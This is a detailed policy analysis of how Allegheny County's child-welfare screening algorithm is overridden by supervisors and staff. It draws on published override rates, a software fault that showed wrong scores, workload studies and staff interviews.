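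A count of overrides measures how often supervisors depart from the default. It includes cases where the supervisor disagreed with both the tool and the screener, but leaves out cases where the screener disagreed with the tool and the supervisor did not override it. The count can therefore miss a good deal of screeners' disagreement with the tool.

### Why closing a report takes more than opening one

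The low-risk protocol sets the opposite default for low-scoring reports on older children. The table gives the procedure for each kind of report from Version 2 on, based on the county's Version 2 methodology report and the account by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

| Type of report | What the screen shows | Starting decision | To close the report | To investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | A notice without a number | Investigate | A supervisor overrides the default and justifies it in writing | Ordinary supervisor review |
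| No protocol | The score | None | Ordinary supervisor review | Ordinary supervisor review |
| Low-risk protocol | A notice without a number | Close | Ordinary supervisor review | Staff change the default, and accounts differ on whether this needs special approval |

The sources disagree about the last cell. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that investigating a low-risk report requires no supervisor approval, while the Allegheny County Department of Human Services states in its 2019 answers that staff have to override these reports to screen them in. Both statements can be true if changing the setting counts as an override but needs no separate approval. The Version 2 methodology report supports that reading, since in it the department requires override documentation for closing a high-risk report but only recommends that staff close a low-risk one. Supervisors review every recommendation,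 so "no approval" presumably means no approval beyond the usual review.

Neither the county nor Rittenhouse and her co-authors explain why the two directions differ. The most likely reason is that county leaders gave priority to preventing deaths and near-deaths, which is also the reason for the cutoff. That priority would justify an extra check on the decision with the worse possible outcome.

The objection to the extra check is that it makes a needless investigation an easier mistake than a wrongful closure. A supervisor who wrongly closes a high-risk report leaves a signed explanation for others to find, while one who wrongly investigates a low-risk family may leave no explanation and is unlikely to be asked for one. Even before the tool, screeners did not hear about needless investigations, so they were probably already cautious about closing reports, and the rule adds to that caution.

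It also fits badly with one of the county's aims. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists reducing intrusive investigations of families who are unlikely to be maltreating a child among the tool's main objectives. The department reports that under Version 1, which had no low-risk default, staff screened in 31 percent of reports in the low category. That category did not exactly match the later protocol, but the figure suggests that requiring staff to justify in writing any investigation of a low-risk family would have affected a substantial number of decisions.

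The county could ask supervisors for a written reason when they investigate a report with a low score, without weakening the check on high scores. Supervisors would have more to write, and some might close a report to avoid it, which is dangerous when the low score is wrong. They face the same temptation with high scores, where they can avoid writing a reason by investigating.

### Overrides in Structured Decision Making

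Supervisors were approving overrides of risk tools before the AFST existed. Structured Decision Making (SDM) is a set of checklist-based tools that guide child welfare decisions. About two-thirds of states use some version of its risk assessment, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Allegheny County used no assessment tool before 2016, so its hotline staff had no override procedure to build on.

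California's version of the SDM family risk assessment is a useful comparison, though workers complete it during an investigation, not at the hotline. The worker's answers to set questions produce a risk level from low to very high. Some circumstances, such as a severe non-accidental injury, automatically raise the level to very high. A worker who still thinks the level is too low can use a discretionary override to raise it by one step, with a reason and a supervisor's approval. At this first assessment, the worker cannot use an override to lower the level.

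Both systems treat underestimating risk as the more dangerous mistake, but SDM is stricter than Allegheny County about overrides in both directions. SDM forbids workers from going below the tool's result at that stage, and a California worker who wants to treat a family as riskier than the tool rates it needs a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, a low-risk report can apparently go to an investigator after only the usual review.

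Unlike the AFST, SDM may also let a worker lower a result without requesting an override. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services criticises manual tools because some of their questions call for subjective answers. A worker who thinks an SDM result is too high could reconsider a borderline answer and so get a lower level. The AFST takes its data from county records, so the screener has no such answers to adjust. A screener who disagrees with a high score has to use the override, where a supervisor sees the disagreement and the county can count it.

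## How often high scores are overridden and whether the overrides are right

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has published one concurrence rate of its own. Between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of the reports that the AFST had marked for mandatory investigation and screened out about 39 percent. The department gives the figure in a footnote to its 2019 impact evaluation summary, without the number of reports or a breakdown by score or supervisor.

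An override rate of 39 percent could mean that supervisors often recognise when the model has misjudged a family, or that they often close reports on children who are in danger. Telling these apart requires evidence on how staff respond to wrong scores and what happens to children after an override. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues write in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that little is known about how frontline staff use such scores. Allegheny County is a partial exception because of a software fault in the first version of its tool.

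### The published rates

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the fault using data from the tool's first 17 months. A 2022 paper with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) applied regression models to the same period and reported somewhat different rates. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states in its 2024 summary that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, citing *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018).

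| Period | Version | Reports counted | Screened in | Screened out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to July 2016 | No tool yet | Would have met the cutoff | 58% | 42% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| January 2015 to July 2016 | No tool yet | Would have met the cutoff | 65% | 35% | Fogliato and colleagues |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | 1 | Correct score met the cutoff | 71% | 29% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
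| August 2016 to December 2017 | 1 | Correct score met the cutoff | 77% | 23% | Fogliato and colleagues |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | 1 | Displayed the mandatory label | 66% | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | 1 | Displayed the label by mistake | 57% | 43% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
| Not stated, published 2018 | 1 | Mandatory screen-ins | About 75% | About 25% | Chouldechova and colleagues, as cited by the county |
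| December 2016 to November 2018 | 1 | Marked for mandatory screen-in | 61% | 39% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |

The county does not appear to have published a comparable rate for Version 2 or Version 3. In its 2024 summary, it says only that supervisors regularly override the defaults, a statement that covers both the low-risk and high-risk protocols. Every override rate in the table is at least eight years old and applies to a model the county has since replaced.

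### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread comes from the software fault. Version 1 often calculated scores from incomplete data, so it mislabeled many reports. Fogliato and colleagues count 2,849 reports that should have displayed the mandatory label because their correct placement score was 18 or more. Only 891 of them did, and another 41 reports displayed it by mistake. The 66 percent in the table is for reports that displayed the label, while the 71 and 77 percent are for reports that should have displayed it.

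Because of the fault, supervisors also had far fewer flagged reports to consider than the roughly 2,800 a year that the county's plans implied. The label appeared on 932 reports over 17 months, or about 660 a year. If supervisors overrode 34 percent, they closed about 220 a year, which is less than one per working day. The true numbers were probably somewhat higher, because the researchers left out reports on families who were already under investigation.

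The periods also differ. The county's count starts in December 2016 and so misses the tool's first four months, when the software showed a score of 0 for newborns. It also runs 11 months longer than the researchers' data. Suppose that the 66 percent rate held from December 2016 to December 2017, and that the number of labelled reports was the same every month. Staff would then have to have screened in about 55 percent in the first 11 months of 2018 to bring the average down to 61:

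(13 × 66 + 11 × 55) ÷ 24 ≈ 61.

On these assumptions, the override rate rose to about 45 percent in 2018. The hotline was short of staff from late 2017, so supervisors may have closed more reports to cope. Or nothing may have changed except how the county counted. The county does not explain in its footnote how it treated families with an open investigation, or reports that staff closed after a field screen.

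The gap between the two papers is harder to explain, because they cover the same months and use the same cutoff. In the first paper, staff screened in about 45 percent of all reports both before and after the launch. In the second, they screened in 63 percent before and 57 percent after. The researchers probably changed which reports they included or what they counted as a screen-in, but they do not discuss the gap. Both papers show a similar rise in the screen-in rate among reports that met the cutoff, and that rise is more informative than the level in either paper.

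The county took its figure of "about a quarter" from a study published in 2018, so the figure probably covers only the tool's first year or so. It is close to the 23 percent in the second paper. The county cited only that study in 2024, which gave readers a much lower override rate than the 39 percent the county itself had calculated over two full years.

The 58 and 65 percent rates are a much better baseline for the county's 61 percent than the developers' older data, in which staff screened in 75 percent of the mandatory group. Pennsylvania expanded mandatory reporting at the end of 2014, and reports rose while the share that staff investigated fell. The 58 and 65 percent rates come from after that change. Comparing the 61 percent with the older 75 percent would be seriously misleading because it would suggest that the rule made staff less likely to investigate high-scoring families.

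### A fault that displayed wrong scores

The fault in Version 1 accidentally created something similar to an experiment in which hotline staff receive false risk scores for real children, and the county let researchers study what happened. Running such an experiment deliberately would be unethical.

When a screener ran the tool, the software queried the county's databases for facts about the family, such as earlier reports or time in jail. Some queries wrongly returned zero. The model could then score a father with two jail stays as if he had none, which would usually make the family's score too low. The screener could still look him up in the county's records and find both stays.

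De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated each score with the right inputs and compared it with the score the screener had seen. They excluded reports that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports involving 27,575 child records. For the period before the launch, they calculated what the scores would have been.

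Wrong scores were common, but most errors were small. According to counts in the later paper by Fogliato and colleagues, the displayed score was too low on 53 percent of reports, too high on 24 percent and exactly right on 22 percent. About 10 percent of scores were off by more than five points.

The tool changed which reports staff investigated. Staff screened in 58 percent of reports whose correct score met the cutoff before the launch and 71 percent after it, with a sharp jump in the month the tool went live. They also screened in fewer reports with low and moderate scores. The overall screen-in rate stayed level, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this is because the county investigates as many reports as its staff can handle.

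Staff screened in 66 percent of all reports that displayed the label but only 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake, so they were not simply following it.

The results are more striking for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Staff were about as likely to screen in a report that should have had the mandatory label whatever its displayed score, even if that score was more than 12 points too low. They also screened in around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but a very small share of those whose correct scores were that low.

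There was much less evidence that staff corrected for scores that were too high. They treated overestimated reports about the same as correctly scored ones, except at the very top of the scale, where they screened in fewer. These errors matter most for the override because an inflated score can trigger an investigation the family would not otherwise have faced.

Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Across all investigated reports, the share accepted for services rose from 18 percent before the launch to 21 percent after it, and the share connected to an existing case rose from 19 to 23 percent. Investigators did not see the scores, so they were not simply agreeing with them, but they may have been responding to the same family histories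 that make a score high.

### How many decisions changed

The rise from 58 to 71 percent gives a rough idea of how many decisions the tool changed. Out of every 100 reports that met the cutoff, staff used to screen out 42 and later screened out 29. The 13 extra investigations are 31 percent of the 42 reports that staff would previously have closed:

(71 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58) = 13 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.31.

On this reading, staff still closed about seven in ten of the high-scoring reports they would have closed without the tool. The result is similar in the second paper, where the screen-in rate rose from 65 to 77 percent. Staff went from closing 35 of every 100 reports to closing 23, or about two-thirds as many.

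The calculation assumes that the tool never led staff to close a high-scoring report they would once have investigated. But it may have done so in some cases, for instance when the displayed score was far too low. If that happened to 5 of the 58, the tool must have turned 18 of the 42 closures into investigations, or 43 percent. The 31 percent is therefore a minimum, as long as the mix of reports stayed the same.

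It also assumes that nothing else at the hotline changed. Fogliato and colleagues tested for an existing trend by comparing 2015 with the first seven months of 2016 and found similar screening rates across the whole scale. That makes it less likely that the August 2016 jump was already under way.

But in the second paper, the screen-in rate for reports below the cutoff fell from 61 to 49 percent after the launch. If the rate for high-scoring reports would have fallen by the same 12 points without the tool, staff would have screened in 53 percent of them instead of 77. The tool would then have reversed 24 of the 47 closures per 100 high-scoring reports, or about half. This probably overstates its effect, because the tool may have caused the drop below the cutoff by showing staff low scores for those reports and using up investigators' time on high-scoring families.

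None of these percentages measures the effect of the approval rule, because fewer than a third of the reports that met the cutoff displayed the label. On the rest, the screener needed no special approval to recommend closing. The raw screening rate was about the same with and without the label. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff investigated more of the unlabelled reports too. Most of those reports still displayed fairly high scores, and working with the tool may have made staff pay more attention to a family's history in general.

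### Do staff catch the tool's mistakes?

De-Arteaga and her co-authors conclude from the scoring fault that people who are free to contradict a model can protect families from its errors. There is fairly good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, weaker evidence that they noticed wrong scores, and still weaker evidence that they were right when they overrode the mandatory screen-in label.

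Only the comparison between 57 and 66 percent deals directly with wrongly labelled reports, and there are just 41 of these in the later paper. With so few, the 57 percent rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent. That range includes the 66 percent for all labelled reports, so the difference could easily be chance.

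Fogliato and colleagues compared reports that carried the label by mistake with similar reports that had no label, and estimate that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the mislabelled reports. Among the families investigated, the county was less likely to accept the mislabelled ones for services or reopen an earlier case. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance, but the researchers take the two together as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite information that it is wrong.

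The two comparisons are compatible. A wrongly labelled family may have been less likely to face an investigation than a correctly labelled one, but more likely than it would have been if the software had worked. In that case, supervisors' overrides removed only part of the harm from the false label.

The samples are much larger for scores that were too low, and both papers find the same pattern. Referrals with underestimated scores had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, after adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. When staff investigated these families, the odds that the county accepted them for services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high. Staff were evidently using information that the displayed score had left out.

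But screeners could make these apparent corrections without noticing an error. Suppose a screener never looks at the score and decides every report from the call and the family's records. If the software misses a father's jail stays and shows a 12 instead of a 19, she still sees the jail stays and recommends an investigation. In the data, she appears to have corrected a mistake. Decisions changed after the launch, so staff as a whole were not ignoring the tool, but some of the apparent corrections may have come from staff who gave the score little weight.

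Fogliato and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a report, so the errors were not random either. A query that wrongly returns zero causes an error only if the family has a record, so families with long histories were probably more likely to get a score that was too low. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. That would explain why staff investigated more of them, and why investigators more often agreed that they needed help.

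Another problem is that the researchers recalculated the scores after some records had changed. If an investigator had found, for example, that a different adult was the alleged perpetrator, the recalculation would use information that nobody had when the call came in. Decisions to investigate could therefore bring the "correct" score closer to what staff had decided. The researchers expect such changes to have had less effect than the faulty queries, which seems reasonable, but they could not reproduce the fault to check.

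A correctly calculated score is still only a prediction of placement. Suppose a supervisor closes a report with a correct score of 19 because the father who accounts for most of the family's record has moved to another state. The study would count this as a departure from a correct recommendation, though it may be exactly what the override is for. The fault shows much more about how staff handled errors in the data than about how they handled families whose scores were misleading despite accurate data, which is a problem supervisors face every day.

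### Who was making the decisions

In 2016 and 2017, screeners could see the records that the software had failed to read, and many had learned to weigh those records before the county introduced risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped screeners make good overrides, and they ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making: A Case Study in Child Abuse Hotline Screening* (2022) reports that less-experienced workers follow the risk score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before their tool arrived. The newer workers' decisions are not necessarily worse, since a senior worker may depart from the score out of habit. But when the score is wrong, a worker who usually agrees with it is less likely to act on other information. After ten years of turnover, probably fewer of Allegheny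 County's staff have made screening decisions without the AFST, so results from its first 17 months may overstate how well the hotline works now.

The tool's display may also have affected screeners' decisions. It showed a score without the facts behind it, so screeners had to look those up in the records. Fogliato and colleagues point out that an explanation on the screen could have helped or hurt. A line reading "jail stays: 0" might have alerted a screener who knew otherwise, or led a busy one not to check.

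Every report with the label needed a supervisor's approval to close, so we cannot tell from the fault whether that requirement led to better overrides, prevented good ones or made little difference. Supervisors may have refused some override requests from screeners who had correctly spotted a false label, but the data used in the two papers record such a refusal as an ordinary screen-in.

### Overrides and workload

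A supervisor may also close a high-scoring report for a reason that has little to do with the family, such as the agency's workload. In *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined whether decisions depended on how busy the agency was. They do not name the county, but it appears to be Allegheny, because two of the five authors work for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. A longer and later manuscript, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*, also describes the same high-risk protocol and on-screen notices that Allegheny County uses. Its data run from January 2017 to November 2022, which would cover all three versions of the AFST.

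The longer manuscript reports that final decisions deviated from the tool 36 percent of the time. This measures something different from the county's 39 percent override rate. The researchers drew their own line at a score of 15, the median, and counted a deviation whenever staff screened out a report at or above 15 or screened in a report below it. Screening out a report with a score of 16 therefore counts as a deviation, even though the county sets no default at that score and staff don't need an override.

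Tossing a coin for every report would produce a deviation rate of about 50 percent, so the 36 percent rate suggests that decisions followed the score moderately across the whole scale. It does not measure deviations specifically among reports above the cutoff.

Staff screened in fewer reports when the county had more open cases. For every 100 additional open cases, the odds that a report was screened in were about 24 percent lower, after adjustment for the score, the allegations, the individual screener and the time of year. The county had about 1,900 open cases on an average day. A report that led to an investigation in a quiet month might therefore have been closed when caseworkers were busier, even if the child was in just as much danger.

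*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening* also describes a U-shaped pattern, in which staff depart from the score more often when workload is low or high. At quiet times they investigate more low-scoring families, and at busy times they close more high-scoring reports. The busy-time finding bears on overrides of high scores, but it is the less certain of the two. The paper's coefficients put the bottom of the U at roughly 2,130 open cases, while the highest number on any day in the data was 2,129. Because the manuscript rounds its coefficients, the true turning point could be as low as 1,830 or well above 2,500. The county may therefore have had few days, or none, busy enough for departures to rise with workload.

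The January version does separate reports by protocol. With the score held constant, the odds that staff screened in a report were about 85 percent higher under the high-risk protocol than outside both protocols. This is the closest published evidence on how staff have treated the default since 2018, though it is not an override rate. The model also gives each extra point on the score the same effect, so part of the difference may come from the top scores themselves rather than the protocol. Both versions are works in progress, and they differ on some basic results, such as whether staff are much less or much more likely to screen in a report on a family with an open case.

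Tang and colleagues argue that staff improve on the tool by considering workload, which the model does not include. An agency with too few investigators has to choose which reports to investigate, and investigations tended to take longer when more were open at once. A supervisor who screens out the least worrying of several high-scoring reports may be helping the children in the others.

An override made because the county is too busy to investigate does not correct an error in the score, since the family's risk is the same as it would have been in a quieter week. If many overrides happen for this reason, a high override rate partly reflects a cutoff that flags more families than the county can investigate. The researchers' early simulations are consistent with this. They suggest that different thresholds for the two protocols could reduce investigations without increasing errors.

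### What happened to the children

The most direct test of an override is what later happens to the child. Neither the workload study nor the two papers on the software fault include later outcomes for children whose high-scoring reports staff screened out, and the county does not appear to have published them. Decisions made after an investigation cannot substitute for these outcomes, because they exist only for families the county investigated.

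Published figures for all screened-out reports are reassuring but of limited use for judging overrides of high scores. The longer workload manuscript gives a false negative rate of 2.28 percent, based on removals within 90 days, but doesn't give the denominator. The Stanford evaluators found that screened-out children were generally no less likely to be the subject of a new report within two months once the tool was in use. Most screened-out reports score below the cutoff, so the rate among high-scoring ones could be much higher than the average.

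As a rough benchmark, 22 percent of the children in the developers' older data who would have had Version 1's mandatory label entered care within two years. If supervisors closed reports with this label at random, a similar share of the children in those reports might later enter care. The share should be clearly lower if supervisors are good at recognising the safer families, so a rate of 5 percent would be encouraging, while 20 percent would suggest that they were adding little to the score.

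This benchmark would still favour the supervisors, because closing a report makes an early removal less likely and can leave harm unrecorded. Hospital records would help, because an injured child may go to hospital whether or not the county has investigated the family.

A better test would compare supervisors. Some probably approve overrides more readily than others, and if similar reports reach them more or less by chance, the difference would act as a natural experiment. Suppose one supervisor closes 45 percent of high-risk reports and another closes 25 percent. If children in the first supervisor's reports later had no more injuries or emergency removals than children in the second's, the additional overrides would have spared families an investigation with little added harm to children. If they had more, the additional overrides would have left children in danger.

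The county has most of what it would need to check whether overrides are right. Its data record the supervisor, score, screener's recommendation and final decision for each report, and the developers have already linked reported children to hospital records. The county plans to give screeners feedback on overrides, but that feedback will not be reliable until the county has followed up the children whose reports staff closed.

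## How the approval step moves discretion to supervisors

A count of overrides leaves out the requests that supervisors refuse. It also leaves out cases in which a screener thought a family didn't need to be investigated but recommended an investigation anyway after seeing the high-risk notice. How often that happens depends partly on how hard it is for a screener to object, and the approval rule makes it harder.

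### Discretion on the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of such decisions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lawmakers write policy in general terms, and a police officer, teacher or social worker has to apply it to one person, usually with too little time and information. Lipsky argued that these small decisions together make up the policy the public actually gets. Following Lipsky, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe street-level bureaucrats in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* as professionals who work closely with clients and make decisions about them by interpreting policy to suit each case.

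Hotline screeners mostly fit this description, but supervisors already made the final decision before the AFST, so the approval rule did not take that authority from screeners. Screeners influence the decision because they talk to the caller, pick out what matters and write the report that the supervisor reads. On an ordinary report, a supervisor with no strong view will probably accept the screener's recommendation, whether or not it is to investigate. On a high-scoring report, a recommendation to investigate is just as easy to accept, but a recommendation against investigating is harder. A screener who wants to leave a family alone therefore has less influence on these reports, and the outcome depends more on the supervisor's willingness to act.

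Saxena and Guha review research suggesting that predictive tools often shift discretion away from front-line staff. Their own evidence comes from two years of fieldwork at a different child welfare agency, where caseworkers fed information to several algorithms and then had to repair the disruption the algorithms caused. The fieldwork is useful background but not evidence about the approval rule, because the AFST draws most of its data from county records and the fieldwork did not cover a hotline default like Allegheny's.

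### When an objection is worth making

A small model shows how the approval rule could change what screeners recommend. Let *q* be the chance that the supervisor approves an override, *b* the value to the screener of getting the better decision, and *c* the cost of asking, in time and exposure to blame. A screener who disagrees with the default seeks an override only if

q × b > c.

The numbers that follow are invented. We can measure *b* and *c* in minutes of trouble that the screener would accept. Suppose *c*, the trouble of asking for an override, is 15 minutes, a few for the conversation and the rest for worry about what happens if the child is later hurt. If the supervisor approves 60 percent of requests, an objection is worth making only when *b* is more than 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 minutes.

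A screener who would put up with 40 minutes of trouble to keep an investigator away from the hungry child's family will ask for an override, because 0.6 × 40 = 24, which is more than the 15 minutes of trouble involved in asking. A colleague who mildly prefers to close the report, with a *b* of 20, will let the default stand, because 0.6 × 20 = 12. If the family had scored 17, with no default to overturn, speaking up might involve 2 minutes of trouble and the chance of agreement might be 90 percent. The colleague would then speak up too, because 0.9 × 20 = 18.

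So screeners drop their weak disagreements first. To illustrate the effect on an override count, suppose screeners disagree with the default on 50 of 100 high-scoring reports. Ten of these disagreements have a *b* of 10, ten have a *b* of 20, and so on up to 50. The burden of asking stays at 15.

| Chance of approval | *b* must exceed | Requests | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7 | 40 | 36 |
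| 60% | 25 | 30 | 18 |
| 40% | 37.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 25% | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Screeners disagree with the default 50 times in every row, but the override count is always lower than that. Overrides also fall faster than the approval rate. When the chance of approval drops from 60 to 40 percent, overrides fall by more than half, because supervisors refuse more requests and screeners make fewer of them. Screeners under the strictest supervisor make no requests, so there are no refusals either, and an analyst who counted only requests and refusals might conclude that everyone in that unit agreed with the tool.

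The model is crude in at least two ways. First, it counts worry about blame in every request, although a screener can be blamed for a closed report only if the supervisor agrees to close it. If 6 of the 15 minutes represent the effort of asking, and the other 9 represent a 60 percent chance of 15 minutes' worry, the condition becomes q × (b − 15) > 6, and the strictest supervisor in the table would receive 20 requests instead of none. Second, the chance of approval varies from report to report, and a screener with good evidence can expect better odds than the table assumes.

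Losing weak objections may do little harm, since a screener who only slightly prefers closing a report may have thin evidence, and the county presumably wants a high score to outweigh it. But *b* measures how much the screener cares about the decision, not how likely she is to be right. A new screener who has noticed something important may give way, while a more stubborn colleague contests many reports.

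The county could probably estimate how many objections screeners drop. If the risk and safety ratings still lock before the score appears, a low rating followed by a recommendation to investigate would often indicate a dropped objection. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners under Version 1 as making their recommendation before running the tool. If the software kept that first recommendation, it would be an even better record of what the screener thought. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of either the ratings or the first recommendations with screeners' final recommendations.

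### Screeners in the first year

Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the hotline's screeners in September 2016, a month after the launch, and again in early 2017. Sixteen of 21 replied the first time and 18 the second. The surveys are only indirect evidence on the approval step because they went only to screeners, not supervisors, and had no question about overrides. The question about how often screeners used the tool also excluded mandatory referrals.

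Screeners had plenty of disagreements with the tool to which the approval rule could apply. In the second survey, half of the screeners lacked confidence in the tool's ability to assess risk, and 15 of the 18 had at least occasionally seen a score that looked wrong to them. The software fault was making many scores wrong at the time, but we can't tell from the survey whether those were the scores that screeners doubted.

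Telling a supervisor was already the most common response to a doubtful score, reported by nine screeners. Three said they went back to the family's records, one relied on research already done, and another contacted the technology staff. But mentioning a strange score is much easier than asking a supervisor to close the report despite it, so these answers may overstate how readily screeners sought overrides.

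Eleven of the 18 screeners rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already searched them. Three screeners said they did not use the tool to inform their recommendations because they had formed them before running it. For these reports, any fresh look at the evidence had to come from the supervisor.

In the second survey, seven screeners said the score always or mostly informed their recommendation, and five said it rarely or never did. Hornby Zeller Associates proposed setting a target for use of the tool, for example that 85 percent of screeners should report using it always or almost always by the end of March 2018. The target would not have required screeners to agree with the score, since they can consider it carefully and still reject it. But when a screener recommends closing a high-scoring report, a manager may find it hard to tell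 whether the screener considered the score or ignored it, and a screener who knows this has another reason to follow the score.

### What staff said five years later

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, give the fullest published account of how staff think about overrides. About five years after the launch, they visited the hotline office twice, interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and watched all nine screeners and two of the supervisors at work. They removed the participant codes from the most sensitive remarks to protect the speakers, so readers can't always tell whether a screener or a supervisor was describing the pressure.

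Screeners and supervisors agreed on the purpose of an override, and both said they based the decision mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which someone made it. One screener recalled that staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the record of a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another said that parents in a custody fight can report each other so often that the score eventually gets high enough for an investigation, whatever the latest allegation is. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers reported only for missing school, whose scores are high because of their families' past use of services.

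#### Screeners

One screener said the score never changed a recommendation, and another thought the tool should have no role at all. A third also claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, but the researchers watched this screener switch from recommending that a report be closed to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it."

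The score was below the cutoff, so closing the report needed no special approval. The screener may have misunderstood when the rule applied, or expected a supervisor to insist on an investigation. Either way, the screener dropped the objection before any supervisor saw it. The researchers watched screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, so this one reversal is striking but can't show how often reversals happen.

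One screener guessed that supervisors who side with the score against a screener may do so to follow directives from the administration. Some of what supervisors said supports this guess.

#### Supervisors

One supervisor told the researchers that "someone's watching" to make sure staff send most high-risk reports to an investigator. Another speaker, whose role the researchers withheld, described screeners asking whether they had to assign a report with a high score and a minor allegation. The speaker would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". This speaker was almost certainly a supervisor, since screeners were asking them for permission. If so, a screener's chance of approval depended partly on the supervisor's own risk of being criticized.

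In a third account, a supervisor followed the default and sent high-risk reports for investigation against their own judgement because of pressure from the organisation. Caseworkers complained about having to investigate these families, and the supervisor found the complaints hard to answer because caseworkers do not see the score. On another occasion, the researchers watched the same supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to spare caseworkers the work.

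All four supervisors said the score helped when they were unsure, and they did not always feel its influence as pressure. One described an "iffy" report that a high score settled. In cases like that, the supervisor is already open to being persuaded, so the default does not conflict with their judgment.

#### Monitoring and the written reasons

Screeners and supervisors had attended or heard about monthly meetings in which the county's analytics team discusses how often staff override mandatory screen-ins. None knew of an official limit, but they believed they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. Some in both roles said that, as a result, they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

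If this is how the office works, part of the discretion that the approval step gives to supervisors passes on to their managers. A supervisor deciding whether to approve an override weighs much the same things as a screener deciding whether to request one, with the paperwork and the monthly figures counting against it. Managers who disapprove of overrides make supervisors less willing to grant them, and screeners who notice this request them less often, as in the lower rows of the table.

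These are staff perceptions, and the county has good reason to watch the override rate, since a very high one could mean that the cutoff is in the wrong place. Supervisors closed 39 percent of mandatory screen-ins between 2016 and 2018, so they were evidently not too afraid to use the override then. The interviews took place later, though, and there is no published override rate for that later period.

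The designers wanted the written justification to slow staff down and make them reflect. Staff told the researchers it was tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think some staff may accept a high-risk default to avoid writing one. A supervisor complained that the justifications usually went unacknowledged. When the county did reply to feedback about a score, staff felt it mostly explained why the score was right, and some stopped sending feedback.

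They also believed they had become less likely to disagree with the tool. This would make sense if supervisors had become less likely to approve override requests while asking remained as burdensome as before. Their belief rests on recollection, however, and the county's figures, which end in 2018, suggest that overrides had, if anything, increased by then.

#### Disagreement that never becomes an override

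Screeners also have some influence over the score, which complicates any count. Since 2018 the model has used the type of allegation, which the screener chooses. One worker who knew this did not want to "go super crazy on allegations" when doing so might raise a score unfairly. Screeners therefore have some room to adjust an AFST score, although the county states that they cannot alter it. They have less room than they would with an SDM questionnaire.

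Staff also described learning how the tool worked by running it without a family member, then adding the person back and comparing the two scores. Kawakami and colleagues do not describe anyone using this method to bring a report's score below the cutoff, and they note that staff cannot change much without making the record less accurate. But a family that scores 17 instead of 18 needs no override, so even a small, sincere choice about how to describe an allegation can determine whether a supervisor has to approve the closure.

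### Caseworkers who could disagree freely

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers could reject a high score without asking anyone for an override. Eiermann and colleagues analysed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports and decided which to investigate. As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20 or to work without one. Teams with access were supposed to look at the score only after discussing the report and reaching an initial view.

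These teams paid attention to scores at either end of the scale and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When an extreme score matched the team's decision, the team took it as confirmation and moved on. When it didn't, the caseworkers usually looked for reasons the score was wrong, such as old family history or parents' drinking that posed no current danger to the child. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns.

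The researchers found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. One involved a possible physical injury that nobody could explain with certainty, and a score of 16 led the team to investigate. The other alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. The team had planned to close the new report, but after seeing a score of 20 they alerted the colleagues handling the earlier referral and proposed a joint investigation.

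Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Each extra point was associated with a change of −0.02 in the log-odds of an investigation, with a standard error of 0.04. Over ten points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a 60 percent decrease in the odds to an increase of nearly 80 percent. We can learn more from the two changed decisions about how teams reasoned than from the regression about how often the score mattered.

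The discussions fit the model in that teams could state their reasons for disagreeing with a score, so they voiced mild disagreements as well as strong ones. In Allegheny County, a screener with the same mild doubt would have to decide whether it was worth raising.

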